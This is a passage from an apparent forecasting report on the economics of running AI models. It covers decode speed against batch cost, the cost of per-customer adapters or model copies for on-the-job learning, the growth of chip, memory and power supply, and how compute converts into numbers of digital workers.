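A provider can speed up decode by spreading the model over more chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil shows that the delay from each exchange grows with the number of chips, so beyond some point adding more chips makes the model slower. The chips also exchange more data when the batch is larger. To go faster, a provider therefore has to serve fewer users at once than would be cheapest, and each user pays for more unused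 computing capacity.

For DeepSeek V3 on H100 chips, Erdil calculates a top speed of 215 tokens per second for one user, ignoring cost. He expects a provider to choose a setup with 54 chips and a batch of 247, which generates 116 tokens per second for each user at $1.10 per million tokens. At the chip efficiency he assumes, the model's arithmetic would account for only about three cents of that. Most of the other $1.07 comes from the small batch and from waiting for the network.

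He chose that setup by assuming that customers value speed highly. To match 2024 market prices, he had to assume that a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. That may be true for people watching a screen, but speed matters less when an AI is processing invoices overnight. A forecaster who estimates the cost of such work from the price of a chat service could therefore overestimate it. But once a batch is large enough, slowing the service further hardly lowers the cost, because each user's arithmetic and KV-cache reads still have to happen.

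Newer racks link more chips together at high speed, so Erdil's H100 figures probably understate how fast a model can run today. The trade-off between speed and cost remains, and it matters most for forecasts that assume very fast AI workers. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a superhuman coder works 30 times as fast as a human engineer. A company that wanted this speed from a large model might have to give up much of the saving from large batches.

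## What it costs to serve a separately trained model for each customer

Serving a model is cheap when many users share one set of weights, so a model that learns separately for each customer could cost far more to run. Patel estimated the difference on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in August 2026. If learning a company's work means changing all the weights, only requests to that company's copy can share a batch. A large company with thousands of sequences running at once could fill a batch by itself. An individual with a private copy would have a batch size of 1 and might use computing power at least 100 times less efficiently.

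Patel says this applies only if each customer's model has its full weights updated, rather than using low-rank adapters. His threshold for an efficient batch, more than 2,400 sequences for DeepSeek V3, comes from Pope's lecture and should be about 5,400. On Epoch AI's rack, where the chips also spend time processing users' input, about 870 users are enough for efficient use.

### The penalty for a single user

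Epoch AI's model of that rack running Kimi K2.6 provides a check on the figure of 100. With a full batch, the rack spends 1.5 milliseconds per user on a request with 1,000 output tokens. The penalty for serving a single user is the time the same request takes when run alone, divided by 1.5 milliseconds.

Suppose the rack reads all trillion weights for every token. The request then takes 869.5 milliseconds, and the penalty is

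869.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 580.

Pope's formula on the Dwarkesh Podcast counts all the weights, which is right only for a large batch. A single token uses 32 billion weights, or 16 GB. Reading them takes 0.028 milliseconds, so 1,000 tokens take about 29 milliseconds including the KV cache and the input, and the penalty falls to about 20.

At that speed, the lone user would receive 34,000 tokens per second, hundreds of times what leading models deliver. Real chips are slower, partly because of a fixed delay that Epoch AI estimates at 5 milliseconds per step. The delay hardly matters when hundreds of users share it, but a lone user waits through all of it for each token. That user gets about 196 tokens per second from a rack that could produce 400,000, a roughly 2,000-fold penalty. Comparing the same user with an ideal rack would give a penalty of more than 3,300, but only the user's speed would then reflect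 real conditions. Speculative decoding, which helps a lone user more than a full batch, might reduce the 2,000 to about 700.

Nobody would give one user a whole rack, though, because four chips can hold the model with room for a long conversation. Kimi's weights take up 500 GB, and each chip has 186 GB of usable memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. Four chips read the active weights more slowly than 72 would, but the fixed delay takes up most of the time needed to generate each token, so the user still gets about 150 tokens per second.

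| Assumption | Tokens per second for one user | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rack, all weights read | 1,150 | 580 |
| Ideal rack, active weights read | 34,000 | 20 |
| Rack with real efficiencies and a 5 ms delay | 196 | 2,000 |
| Four chips with the same efficiencies and delay | 150 | 150 |

Benchmarks point to a somewhat lower figure. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* puts the cost of a million tokens, input and output combined, on Nvidia B200 chips at $0.04 with about 736 users and $0.29 with about nine, whose output was 2.5 times as fast. If one user had the nine-user machine alone and it ran no faster, the cost would be nine times as high, or about 66 times the $0.04 figure. On the GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis found a similar cost, $0.33, at a similar speed with about 256 users. Chips are counted differently for the two systems, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea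 that small groups need small machines.

Patel's "100x+" is therefore about right for a model of this size, but the shared cost is so low that the increase may not be prohibitive. At $2 per chip-hour, four chips cost $8 an hour, about a quarter of the $30 wage in the earlier example. The number of chips is a bigger obstacle, because a rack that could serve 870 users from shared weights could serve only 18 if each user needed four chips.

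### Many agents working for one customer

Nesov says full updates would be affordable for a single customer running a swarm of agents on one problem. The agents could share a batch, and the provider could keep updating their common weights as they worked. He considers this too niche to be the first form of continual learning that companies deploy.

It may be less niche than he thought. According to reports collected by Epoch AI, Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi's prices, that would buy about 25 million output tokens, enough to keep 25 agents writing at 35 tokens per second for an eight-hour day. An engineer who used the full allowance would be well past the nine-user point in SemiAnalysis' measurements, where the penalty was about seven.

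Epoch AI also estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each use about a million output tokens per day. Over an eight-hour day, that is equivalent to one agent per employee running at the same speed, so a company with about 870 employees who use that much could fill an efficient batch with its own traffic.

But a company's agents would all have to use the same copy. Patel's video editor needs to learn a particular show and audience, and the company's accountants would need different lessons. If a company ran 1,000 agents in 200 specialised roles, with a separate copy for each role, each copy would serve an average batch of five. Big organisations have the advantage Patel describes only if they can teach one copy many jobs without new lessons damaging old ones.

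### Whether adapters keep batching intact

Nesov expects the first methods that companies call continual learning to avoid full updates. He thinks adapters with perhaps 100 times fewer weights than the model could be almost as capable, and would let users keep sharing batches, much as they do now with separate KV caches.

Memory is the easiest part of this to check. Kimi's weights leave 12.9 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes free, and each token of context takes about 35 kilobytes. The table compares adapters with 0.1% and 1% as many weights as the model, stored at one byte per weight.

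| | 0.1% adapter | 1% adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 GB | 10 GB |
| Context that takes up the same space | 29,000 tokens | 286,000 tokens |
| Adapters that fill the rack | 12,900 | 1,290 |
| Users who fit, with 8,000 tokens of context each | 10,100 | 1,250 |
| Cost with 870 users, reading only the active part | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| Cost with 870 users, reading the whole adapter | 2.2 times | 12.6 times |

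Either size leaves room for an efficient batch of 870, even if every user has a different adapter. Reading the adapters is more of a problem, because each one adds its own data to every step, as a KV cache does. If the adapter's weights are spread evenly over the experts, a token needs only the weights for the experts it uses, and serving costs only a little more. If the weights are all in layers that every token passes through, the machine has to read the whole adapter for every token, and a 1% adapter makes serving nearly 13 times as expensive.

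Adapters for sparse models can also be much larger than 1% of the model's size. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan et al., 2026) lists adapter sizes at rank 64. For Llama 3 70B, which uses all its weights for every token, an adapter takes 1.05 GB beside 140 GB of weights. For the sparse Qwen3 30B, it takes 6.18 GB beside 60 GB, or about 10%, because each of the 128 experts in a layer needs its own small matrices. At 10%, an adapter for a trillion-weight model would take 100 GB, and about 130 adapters would fill the rack, long before the batch reached 870.

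Lowering an adapter's rank shrinks it roughly in proportion. The rank-16 adapter for Qwen3 30B in *MinT* (2026) takes 2.8% as much space as the model. *HELLoRA* (2026) adds adapters only to the experts that a task uses most. On the small sparse model OLMoE, this reduced the adapter from 4.3% of the weights to 0.68%, and the test score rose from 26.4 to 29.5. Nesov's factor of 100 is therefore achievable with careful choices of rank and placement, but nobody knows whether adapters this small can hold months of experience in a job.

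### Software for serving many adapters

A provider could add an adapter's product *BA* to the main weights in advance. The model would then run at its normal speed, but the provider would need a full copy of the weights for each customer again. To keep the batch together, the software uses the fact that, for an input *x*,

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

The chips read *W* once to calculate *Wx* for everybody in the batch. They then use each user's adapter to calculate a small correction, *B*(*Ax*), and add it to that user's result. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviews 62 systems in this field. Most build on the same idea, and widely used serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang already support it.

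For the rank-16 example matrix, the correction adds only about 1% to the arithmetic but can add far more to the time. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran batches of 256 requests through vLLM and varied the number of adapters. Going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time for one step from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, and from 36 to 80 on Mistral 7B. This is partly because vLLM prepares enough parallel work for the whole batch for each adapter, even one that serves only a couple of requests. Sizing the work to the busiest adapter instead reduced the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

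Li and colleagues also tried dropping the adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. Together with the better sizing, this raised the number of requests served by up to three times, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.9%. It fell more on mathematics and science questions, so this method may not suit an agent whose adapter holds a practised skill.

The overhead is smaller with a single adapter. In *MinT*, Qwen3 30B generated 5.7 tokens per second with the adapter kept separate and 6.9 with it merged into the weights.

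Delays are longer when a request needs an adapter that isn't in the chips' memory. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for a sparse model on eight chips. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for their first token. The batch also ran partly empty because requests were stuck in the queue. The researchers' solution was to keep the adapters on separate chips shared by several copies of the base model, which let the system handle about three times as many requests within the same time limits.

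*MinT* shows that a system can store far more adapters than it can serve at once. Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million adapters for Qwen3 30B, but one four-chip machine kept only about 550 of them in ordinary memory and combined 64 in a batch. The machine loaded new adapters one at a time, taking about 1.4 seconds for each. Mind Lab then made loading more than eight times as fast by packing the files differently.

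*Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (Wang, Kübler and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting an adapter over several chips adds communication that is small in theory but can be large in practice. A KV cache computed with one adapter is also generally invalid with another, so an agent whose adapter changes every night would have to reprocess its notes every morning, and agents with different adapters could not share the cache of a long document.

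Kliukovkin found that only three of the 62 systems had been tested on sparse models, and that the typical main experiment used 20 adapters. In one production service with over a thousand adapters, the five most popular received more than 70% of the requests. If every worker had a personal adapter, requests would be spread much more evenly, so the software would have to fetch adapters more often. A doubling of serving cost is a reasonable guess for now, but nobody has published a test with hundreds of personal adapters on a trillion-weight model.

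As a compromise, some systems train a full copy of the model for each customer but store only a compressed version of its differences from the base model, which they apply separately for each customer. Even at one bit per weight, the differences for a trillion-weight model would take 125 GB, so a rack could store them for only about 100 customers.

### The cost of the training

Patel's claim is about serving the model, but the customer also has to pay for the learning. The best-known estimate comes second-hand from Liu (2025), *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party*, which recalls a guest at a dinner in May 2025. The guest had worked out that OpenAI would have to charge an extra $20 to $100 a month for a version of ChatGPT that learned about its user. Liu doesn't name the guest, but it was probably Patel, because the guest also complained about using models to clean up transcripts and write tweet threads.

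Liu relays other guests' reasoning that running a model takes two operations per active weight for each token, and that the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes another four. Training on everything the model handles therefore triples the arithmetic, which would raise the price of a $20 subscription to $60. Training only the later half of the layers would cut the backward pass to two operations and the price to $40. These estimates cover only the arithmetic and leave out the cost of serving the new weights to one person, which could be much larger for full updates.

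Published prices give a similar figure. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, has charged $0.44 per million tokens for an 8-billion-weight model since July 2026 (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). Kimi uses four times as many weights per token, so a proportional price would be about $1.76. At that price, an agent that writes a million tokens a day could train on all of them once for about $37 a month, or 22 cents per working hour. Reinforcement learning with 16 attempts at each task would cost about $3.50 per working hour for training, plus perhaps another dollar to generate the extra attempts.

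Providers can share much of this work between customers if they train adapters. The base model stays fixed, so one pass through it can serve several adapters in training, as *ALTO* (2026) explains. The training system *Miles v0.1* (2026) can mix examples from several customers' adapters in one batch, though this feature is still experimental.

Full updates are more expensive because the machine has to store extra numbers for every weight during training. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for serving, so a trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, more than one rack holds. The arithmetic itself is quick. A million tokens take

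1,000,000 × 32 billion × 6 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about one second of a rack's advertised speed. Most of a nightly session for one person would go on loading that person's copy, saving it and sending it back to the serving machine. If the job occupied two racks for ten minutes, it would cost $48, or $6 for each hour of an eight-hour day. If 700 agents at one firm shared the copy, the same session would cost about 7 cents per agent, or roughly a cent for each hour of work.

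Pooled updates avoid nearly all of these costs because the provider trains one model that everybody uses. At $1.76 per million tokens, each billion tokens in one of Cursor's training cycles would cost $1,760, which is little when divided among many users.

Training can also use computing capacity that would otherwise be idle. *MACE* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran retraining and serving together on a server that was less than 30% busy, and users got their answers sooner than when the two jobs took turns. On a small device that was already over 80% busy, running them together made almost no difference. Both experiments used small models with adapters.

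The price a customer pays may differ from the cost of serving the model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who let a model train on their work, and may withhold their best models from those who don't. He also expects a model with months of experience at one firm to be hard to replace, so its provider could later charge a large margin over the cost of the chips.

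### Four ways to pay for experience

The table compares these costs for an hour of work, in which an agent writes 125,000 tokens, about 35 per second, with eight times as much input. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures, serving that hour with shared weights costs about 5 cents. Every row assumes a model of Kimi's size and leaves out profit margins, idle time and failed attempts. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost 50 cents, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the amounts.

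| How the AI keeps its experience | Cost per hour of work | Who can afford it first | Does it delay wide automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in context (500,000 tokens) | About $0.55, mostly for reading the KV cache | Anyone with a subscription | No, if text can hold what the job teaches |
| Adapter for each customer | About $0.30 with one pass over the day's text, or $5 with 16 attempts per task | Individuals and small firms | Slightly, unless the adapters have to be large |
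| Full copy for each customer | $9 to $14 for one agent, or under $0.10 each for about 700 agents sharing a copy | Firms with hundreds of agents in similar jobs | Yes for small firms and specialised roles, mainly because of the chips needed |
| Pooled updates for everybody | $0.05 to $0.30 | Every customer, once the provider has enough users | No for common skills, but private and specialised ones still need another method |

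The range for one agent with a full copy includes $6 for the nightly training. Serving costs $3 if other customers can use the machine between requests and $8 if it stays reserved for the whole hour. These costs are below a $30 wage, but Kimi is smaller than many frontier models. A model that needed four times as many chips would cost $32 an hour to keep reserved for one agent, so a full copy for each worker would cost more than the wage as well as use up the supply of chips.

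## How fast the supply of AI hardware can grow

If each worker's AI needs its own copy of the weights, a shortage of chips may hold back automation before their price does. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to go into service, so fewer were running, about 16 million if the delay is three months and 12 million if it is six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

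Growth has been slower recently. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Mantell and Stewart note that it grew about sixfold in 2023. They also mention signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

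The total tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so chip makers sold about 13 million that year. If they sell 2.5 times as many in 2026, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to roughly 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If sales then keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total's annual growth will gradually fall towards the same rate.

### From wafer to working data centre

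A foundry takes several months to make the processors on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base, whose dense wiring moves data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board could. The finished chips go into racks in a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them. The lead times in the table are rough industry norms.

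| Link | Time to add capacity | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Two to four years for a new factory | One foundry makes most AI chips |
| Advanced packaging | One to two years for a new line | Output still rising quickly |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two to three years for a new factory | Largely sold out for years ahead |
| Data centres | One to three years for a large site | Construction is behind demand |
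| Electricity | One to two years for on-site generators, often longer for a big grid connection | Needs perhaps 20 more gigawatts this year |

The foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it produces for Google, suggest that TSMC and the packaging plants could still increase their output in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was 65% more chips and twice the computing power of the previous quarter. Broadcom may have taken capacity that another chip designer would have used, but such a jump would have been very hard if fabrication or packaging output had stopped growing entirely.

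Memory supply is tighter. SK Hynix, which supplies HBM to Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030, and its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Reports differ on how much of its capacity the company has already sold. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, while *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) reports that it is sold out through 2029. Both could be right if SK Hynix has promised the rest to customers without signing long-term contracts.

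The other two large makers have also sold future output. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory and Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027. Some buyers sign five-year contracts and pay billions in advance.

Even so, buyers don't get all the memory they want. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that makers had settled most of their 2027 allocations by August 2026. Most customers received only 60 to 70% of what they first requested, according to 3DM's *AI吃掉全部产能！三星、海力士、美光2027年内存已提前卖光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the trade press. The real shortfall may be smaller, since buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

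AI companies have outbid makers of phones and laptops for memory, but there isn't much left to take. Faisal reports that AI data centres will use more than 70% of the high-end memory chips made in 2026. Taking all the rest would give them a one-time increase of at most 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). After that, growth depends on new factories and on fitting more memory into each chip. SK Hynix is spending at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025, and still expects the shortage to continue.

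The last two links are buildings and power. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, so the wait is mostly for the site. The largest known AI data centre is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's figures, it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 20 million chips sold by then would need about 22 gigawatts.

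OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year while its electricity needs have tripled. If the rest of the industry's energy efficiency improves as quickly, the 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 will need about 44 gigawatts. The increase in electricity demand equals about 20 more sites the size of New Carlisle in a single year. The United States bears most of this burden because, according to Mantell and Stewart, it has received 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022.

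Memory is probably the tightest constraint on the supply of AI hardware at the moment. Chip makers are paying for it years in advance. If data centres or power were holding the industry back more, finished chips would pile up in warehouses and chip makers would order less memory. The main constraint could easily change, however, and at any one site the lack of a grid connection may matter far more than the world supply of high-bandwidth memory.

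A memory shortage is particularly bad for AI that learns on the job, because long records of past work and private copies of the model's weights both take up high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's newer GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, compared with the GB200's 13.4, so it can hold more of these records and copies, but it reads them no faster.

### World capacity and demand for tokens

Epoch AI scaled up its model of one rack to estimate how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which together had around 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed every chip runs a model like Kimi K2.6 and each request produces 1,000 tokens of output.

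| Input per request | World output from these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

This is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. Agents are closer to the lower end, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that they now account for most of the traffic providers serve. But in the programming sessions behind the paper's benchmark, over 95% of the input was already in a KV cache, so Epoch AI's lowest figure is probably too low for agents.

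Demand is harder to measure. Google says it processes about 1.2 billion tokens per second, including input, of which 130 million might be output. The research firm Exponential View estimates that all providers together process around 5 billion per second, also including input. The chips in the table could handle all of that if inputs were short or medium in length. But both totals have been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

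Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens would be needed if programmers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. There are about 30 million programmers, and 47% of those in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If each daily user needed as many tokens as the average Meta employee, together they would need about 200 million per second. If each used the top allowance for Apple's engineers, they would need 4 billion per second.

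The gap between those two figures is twentyfold, but it makes surprisingly little difference to the date of a shortage. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4 times, demand catches up by a factor of 2.9 each year. The time until they meet is

years = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4).

With supply at 6 billion tokens per second, demand would exceed supply in about five months under the high estimate of demand and in a little over three years under the low one. Counting from the end of 2025, a shortage would begin between spring 2026 and early 2029. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, the high estimate already exceeds supply, and the low one would do so by late 2026.

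The tenfold growth rate is the weakest part of this calculation. It is based on the number of tokens that providers served, which can't exceed what their chips can produce. Token use grew faster than the supply of chips for so long partly because models became cheaper to run and prices fell. If providers run out of ways to make models cheaper to run, the number of tokens served will grow more slowly, even if people want just as many.

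### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The estimate of 3.4 times a year may also be too low for some work. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times over the year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6 times.

Computing power is usually counted in arithmetic operations per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also includes memory and communication between chips. Long agent sessions depend heavily on both, so a chip with better memory and better links can run many more agents than its arithmetic speed would suggest.

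The new chips don't have to be far better than the old ones to produce the difference. Suppose last year's chips did 100 units of agent work with 100 units of arithmetic, and new chips then added 160 units of arithmetic, bringing the total to 260. If total agent work grew to 460 units, the new chips did 360 of those, or 2.25 per unit of arithmetic, compared with 1 for the old chips.

Tests on real machines suggest that such an improvement is plausible. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, one of Nvidia's newest chips has about 2.4 times the arithmetic power of an H100. Yet SemiAnalysis measured the GB300 rack at up to 65 times the performance of a well-tuned H100 system at the same 8-bit precision. That maximum comes from the conditions that most favour the new rack, so the typical gain is smaller.

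A forecaster shouldn't extend the 4.6 figure very far into the future. Part of the gain comes from replacing machines that linked eight chips with racks that link 72, and although later racks may link more, the biggest step has probably already happened. If memory and links kept improving faster than arithmetic, arithmetic would also become the limit again. Epoch AI used this argument in May when it projected the same growth for long and short requests, although memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year. For the next year or two, 4.6 seems a reasonable upper estimate for agents with long records. For training or work with short inputs, the growth of raw computing power is a better guide.

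### Prices and rationing

A shortage first shows up in prices. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity averaged around 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year, so each cost about $2 per hour. By May 2026, the price of chip time had risen by about 30%. At $2.60, an hour of work by the AI in the earlier example would cost $15.60 instead of $12, still well below the $30 wage. In the third quarter, SK Hynix kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit, so much of what buyers pay for memory reflects scarcity rather than production costs.

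The AI labs that most need computing power are paying a lot for it. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. That is almost as much as OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium.

Providers also ration usage. Anthropic, for example, has reduced quotas at busy times and given customers incentives to work at other hours. Off-peak work is practical for an agent that can process invoices overnight, but less so for one that has to answer colleagues during the day.

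Epoch AI expects many everyday users to move to smaller models, leaving the largest for work such as programming that can justify a high price. Those users may not lose much, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that only a very large model can do today would cost about a ninth as much in a year. Jobs that need the best model available don't benefit from this decline, and if Patel is right about learning on the job, these may include most whole jobs at first.

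### How much the leading labs hold

The leading labs used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with shares of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
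| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the labs held about 38% of AI chips. The rest were used for work such as recommending posts and advertisements, running open models, and generating images and video. Some of these chips could switch to running agents if that paid better, so a forecast based only on the labs' own chips would understate the supply available for agents.

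AI labs use only part of their computing to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to research, and most of that was for experiments rather than the final training of models. The distinction between research and serving is becoming less clear as AI agents do more of the research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about once a month. Those agents use chips that could otherwise run AI office workers for customers.

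The two biggest independent labs are still increasing their share of the world's computing. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In an example from Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips.

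### Who pays for the expansion

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. It already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead the expansion. To expand faster, they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or persuade customers to commit in advance.

Customers are committing to buy computing on a huge scale. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes $265.6 billion in fixed payments for computing. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so these payments equal more than six years of spending at that rate. Such commitments help cloud companies pay for new sites, but they depend on revenue continuing to rise at a few AI labs.

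Central banks have begun to estimate how much their economies depend on AI-related investment. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that it accounted for almost 40% of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The Bank of Korea warned in October 2026 that the country's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if big US technology companies cut back.

Shareholders seem to take that possibility seriously. On the day SK Hynix reported record profits, its shares were still about 50% below their mid-year peak because investors worried about data centre delays and returns on AI. In early November, the Nasdaq 100 index lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres, according to a headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). Memory makers also face the risk that demand will slow just as their new factories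 open. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Thomas Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity after the shortage. A glut would hurt the makers but make AI workers cheaper to run.

### Whether growth must slow around 2030

The first argument for a slowdown is cost. AI chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so for the amount of computing sold to keep growing 2.5 times a year, spending has to grow about 1.9 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.3). The table compares this growth with slower growth, starting from $1 trillion of spending and 53 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It assumes that power needs per unit of computing keep falling as they have at OpenAI, and that no chips wear out.

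| Growth of spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Total computing at the end of 2030 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | 320 million H100-equivalents | 80 gigawatts |
| 70% a year, the recent rate for large cloud companies | $8 trillion | 1.4 billion | 370 gigawatts |
| 92% a year, enough to keep sales growing 2.5 times | $14 trillion | 2.2 billion | 560 gigawatts |

Reaching the last row would take more than a tenth of the world's current economic output and more electricity than the United States now uses on average. Factory capacity is also a constraint, because AI companies have grown quickly partly by taking over capacity that once made other products. Once they have taken most of it, they will need new factories to keep growing.

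Epoch AI concludes that the labs' growth of about fourfold a year can't last unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. The main argument for continued growth is that AI might do that. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so $14 trillion would be affordable if AI could do most of their work. But investors would have to pay for most of the chips before the AI had earned that money, and work on the factories would have to start several years before that, so a breakthrough in on-the-job learning in 2029 would do little to increase the supply of chips in 2030.

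A better argument against a sharp slowdown is that chips and software can do more with the same power. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its previous generation of chips. The company is advertising its own product and chose a favourable case, but even a much smaller gain would weaken the argument that limited electricity will cause a sharp slowdown. Models also keep getting cheaper to run at a given level of ability.

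Total computing power would still grow if spending stayed at its 2026 level, as the first row shows. By the end of 2030 it would be 16 times what it was at the end of 2025, but only a seventh of what the fastest path would provide. At the present rate of growth, computing power increases sevenfold in about two years. With flat spending, however, the world would not reach 2.2 billion H100-equivalents until 2037, so a forecast that depends on that many chips would be delayed by about seven years.

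## Converting computing capacity into a number of workers

To turn a number of chips into a number of workers, a forecaster needs to know how much computing an AI uses to do a day's work. Published figures for this differ by a factor of several hundred, far more than estimates of the number of chips do. Epoch AI compared three of these figures in October 2025, when it estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million digital workers. The inputs to that estimate are out of date, but the method still works with newer ones.

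### Three answers from the same chips

Epoch AI began by estimating how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. It assumed that the company had 480,000 H100-equivalents for serving customers and that they ran at 5 to 30% of their top speed, or about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the company could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage, was about 20 trillion, assuming 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more tokens from developers. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

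Epoch AI then divided 19 trillion tokens by the number of tokens in one person's working day, which it estimated in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour. At eight times that per day, the same tokens would match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two results into an estimate of 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

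Some older forecasts divided computing power by that of the human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips equal about 100,000 people. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run day and night and that each digital worker does eight hours of work a day.

| Conversion | Computing for one day's work | Digital workers at OpenAI | H100-hours per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
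| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million | 0.06 to 0.6 |
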